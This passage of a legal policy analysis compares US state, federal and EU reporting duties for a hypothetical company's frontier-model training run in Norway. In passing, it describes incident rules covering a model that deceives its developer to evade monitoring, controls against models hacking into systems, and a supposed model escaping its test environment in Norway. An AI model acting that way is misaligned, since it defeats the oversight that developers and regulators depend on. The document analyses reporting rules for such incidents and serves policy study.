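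According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without a statute behind it, and the order invokes none. That is probably right about an open licensing scheme. But the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and those have their own statute, so officials can hold up a release without writing a licensing rule that a court could strike down.

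This pressure works through the release of finished models, so none of it would make the Delaware company disclose its run in February. Training in Norway might slightly reduce the government's leverage. Export controls apply mainly to items that are in the United States, originate there, or are made abroad with certain US technology, so they cover a model trained in Norway on American chips less clearly than one trained in Texas. That difference would disappear once an engineer copied the weights to San Francisco.

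### What six companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An order Trump signed the same day requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence."

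According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the companies committed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others.

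The accord goes further than the June framework in that its controls apply during training as well as deployment, but no layer includes a report to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the six companies agreed on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. If the Delaware company had signed, its standards would be due the day before its run began. Its board and auditor might then learn a good deal about the run in Norway without officials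 in Washington learning anything about it.

Arnold & Porter warned that a company that breaks its public commitments could face claims for unfair or deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it misled investors. A signatory that left its foreign clusters out of the controls, arguing that the accord covered only American sites, would have a weak defence, because the accord is about models and makes no exception for where they are.

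In October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump put under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Neither the June order nor the accord legally requires such reports, but a developer whose model broke out of its test environment in Norway would be unwise to withhold one.

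### California's law covers the developer, wherever it trains

The state laws are binding. California's came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It regulates entities that "trained or initiated the training of" such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

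BIS's 2024 definition depended on who the company was and left out foreign subsidiaries. California's definition covers companies based on what they did, regardless of their nationality or where the training took place. If a Norwegian subsidiary trains a model on its parent's instructions, the parent has arguably "initiated" the training and the subsidiary has carried it out, so both could be frontier developers.

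The definition also applies early. It includes a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, so the Delaware company becomes a frontier developer on 1 February at the latest, even though the run won't reach 10^26 operations until about 23 February. But starting a run doesn't itself trigger a report. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, summarised the four main duties:

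| Duty under SB 53 | When it would apply to the Delaware company |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on its website | Already in place, if it has trained a frontier model before |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | By 1 June, when it releases the model |
| Send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses |
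| Report critical safety incidents to the same office | Within 15 days of discovering one |

Only "large" developers must produce the framework and the risk assessments. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company doing the same run in Norway would have to produce only the release report and any incident reports.

The risk assessments come closest to what BIS wanted. They cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, so the company might have to send California a summary about the new model in the spring, before outsiders could use it. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The summary needn't describe the training run, the cluster or the country where the run took place.

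An incident during training could in principle require a report. One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If that happened in Norway in March, the company would have to tell California within 15 days. But if intruders copied the weights from the Norwegian cluster, the company would have to report it only if the theft led to death or bodily injury. I think this is the most serious omission for officials concerned with national security, because stolen weights are dangerous long before anybody is hurt.

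A Delaware company could object that California has no authority to regulate a training run in Norway. California's courts apply a presumption against extraterritoriality much like the federal one, but the company would probably lose if it sells the model in California. The company's duties, like those BIS proposed, are only to supply information. The Supreme Court also tolerated a state law's effects elsewhere in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where it rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of those pigs were raised in other states. A company that trained abroad and never offered its model to Californians would have a better case.

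### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, a month before the run begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares them with California's law. All three set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and for the largest developers at $500 million in revenue.

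The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, which is California's wording in the present tense. That phrase doesn't depend on where the training happens. Illinois counts the original training run together with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by training a model in Texas and fine-tuning it in Norway. BIS left open whether to count these together.

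The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Even under that condition, the Delaware company would be covered once it sold access to customers in New York. Lawmakers rewrote much of the law in early 2026, bringing it closer to California's. WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) that developers had to register with the state from November 2026. The Delaware company may therefore have to identify itself to New York before it has decided on the training run, but registering does not notify the state of any particular run.

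The deadlines are tighter than California's. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers in both states must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. In Illinois the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and the report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Developers must report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute doesn't make clear whether that authority could be the Norwegian police if the model is trained in Norway, but they would be the obvious people to call about a danger at the site.

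Illinois also has a new requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor's report must cover the developer's internal controls, any material departures from its duties and the auditor's conflicts of interest (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the state.

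An audit of this kind could reach the Norwegian cluster. If the company's safety framework promises to protect unreleased weights, an auditor checking that promise would have reason to ask how the company kept them safe in a building it doesn't own. BIS wanted to ask much the same question in 2024. The auditor would probably ask after the run had ended, though, and the state would receive only what was left after redaction.

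Large developers must file a disclosure statement in Illinois from 1 January 2027 and pay fees. The state can impose civil penalties, but private citizens can't sue under the Act. The Act has what McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* calls an interoperability provision, for developers that already comply with designated federal requirements. The Delaware company has no such federal reporting requirements to meet.

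### The notice to Brussels

Of the duties compared here, only the one in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act would probably make the company report before training ends. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

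The Delaware company has booked enough computing power for twenty times the threshold, so it knows on 15 December that its model will qualify. The notice is due by 29 December, almost five weeks before the run starts. If the company waited until the run had passed 10^25 operations, it would be waiting until 3 February, a little over two days in. The notice would then be due by 17 February, a month before the run ended.

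The Delaware company could argue for a much later date, 1 June, because the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. That reading would give little effect to the Act's words about a threshold that "will be met". It also fits poorly with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, under which providers should estimate their computing power before the main training run begins. The argument is stronger for a company that has not decided whether to sell the model in Europe, and a company that never sells it there has no duty to notify.

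An American company comes under the EU AI Act by selling its model in the EU. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model, "or has" one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the provider is established. It doesn't matter whether the model was trained in Norway, which is outside the EU, or in Texas. A parent that had its Norwegian subsidiary develop the model and then sold it in the EU would still be the provider, so it couldn't avoid the Act by using a subsidiary, as it could have avoided the BIS rule. A company that trained in Spain but sold only in America would not have to notify.

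The notice is narrower than a BIS questionnaire. It must show that the model meets the condition, which for most companies means giving the number of operations. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model itself if the provider does not submit a notice.

Other duties follow when the model goes on the market. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. It must keep documentation that includes the computing power and time used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyber attacks. The duty to protect against cyber attacks also covers servers outside Europe.

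The EU AI Act gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $2 billion could be fined up to $60 million, far more than the maximum fine under section 705.

The European Commission could learn in December of an American company's training run in Norway, while US officials might not hear of it until the company makes a voluntary submission in May. The Commission has to protect confidential information, and the EU AI Act gives the US government no right to see the notice, though the company could send US officials a copy.

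### Proposals for a federal duty

None of the federal arrangements fills that gap, and several groups want Congress to act. OpenAI proposed a national system in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the June order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, calls the proposal's core "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, then bar the states from having their own. OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to measure how much AI was speeding up its own development. In September the company called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

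A federal law that copied the state laws would give the Delaware company a single deadline for reporting incidents. It would not require the company to give notice of the training run, since none of the three states requires that. CAISI could get information earlier if its measurements covered models still in development, but that would depend on what Congress allowed it to demand.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has gone further. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint it published in August, calls for binding federal standards for each developer's safety framework, independent checks and transparency. In October the group proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The disclosure would cover the period before release,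 so the government would presumably learn if AI agents were writing the Delaware company's training code or supervising the run in Norway.

In May, the group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) had also advised the White House to regulate developers, not individual models, because a system's abilities come from the base model, the software around it and the computing power it uses. Regulating developers would work for training abroad too, provided the rules addressed subsidiaries.

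Members of Congress have drafts of their own:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, wrote that a bipartisan draft released that week would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.
- Trahan also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian control. She told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".
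- The Center for American Progress mentions an AI Kill Switch Act as another early attempt. The think tank itself wants a law that lets the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

The main objection is that a federal process would protect the largest companies. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the June order's voluntary approach but warned that classified tests and federal decisions could turn into gatekeeping that favours incumbents, slows innovation and gives future administrations leverage over developers. Smaller companies and makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, told Nolan they fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Adam Thierer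 of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the Trump administration's secret process to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

These are good objections to secret approval, but they apply much less to a report. If a company sends a notice in January and may train in February whatever officials answer, they cannot hold up a release. A published form and threshold would also let a smaller developer see whether it had to comply. Stout's worry about leverage remains in part, because an official who knows about a run in advance can pressure the company earlier. Under OpenAI's plan, the Delaware company could go for a year or more with no binding duty to report anything to an American authority if Congress overrode the state laws before a federal agency was ready to enforce federal rules.

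Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026, and no executive order issued in November or early December seems to have created a duty at the training stage. The accord's new deadlines are not legally binding, and the November rule on chip exports applies to suppliers, not developers. The order gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" to him, but did not specify whether the proposal would be made public. Such a definition could one day change the reach of federal AI laws.

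The table sets out what the Delaware company would have to do under each regime for its run in Norway.

| Regime | Status | Who reports | Stage | To whom | Does the place of training matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | In force until 11 December 2026 unless renewed, but no current AI survey is known | Nobody, unless BIS sends a survey | Whenever BIS asks | BIS | Unsettled |
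| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, under an unpublished framework | Developers of models that pass a classified cyber test | After training, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A group of federal officials | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December 2026 | The six signatories | During training and deployment | Their own boards, which hear from internal teams and outside auditors | No |
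| California SB 53 | In force | A developer that trains a frontier model or initiates the training, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | At release, after incidents, and periodically on risks from internal use | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | No, though a company with no California business might object |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with a similar revenue test | Mainly at release and within 72 hours of an incident | The public and the state | Probably not, if the company sells the model in New York |
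| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | A developer that trains a frontier model or initiates the training, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | At release, within 72 hours of an incident, and through a yearly audit | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | No, with the same possible objection as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | A provider that puts a model trained with more than 10^25 operations on the EU market | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, so probably before training | The European Commission | No, because the duty depends on selling in the EU |
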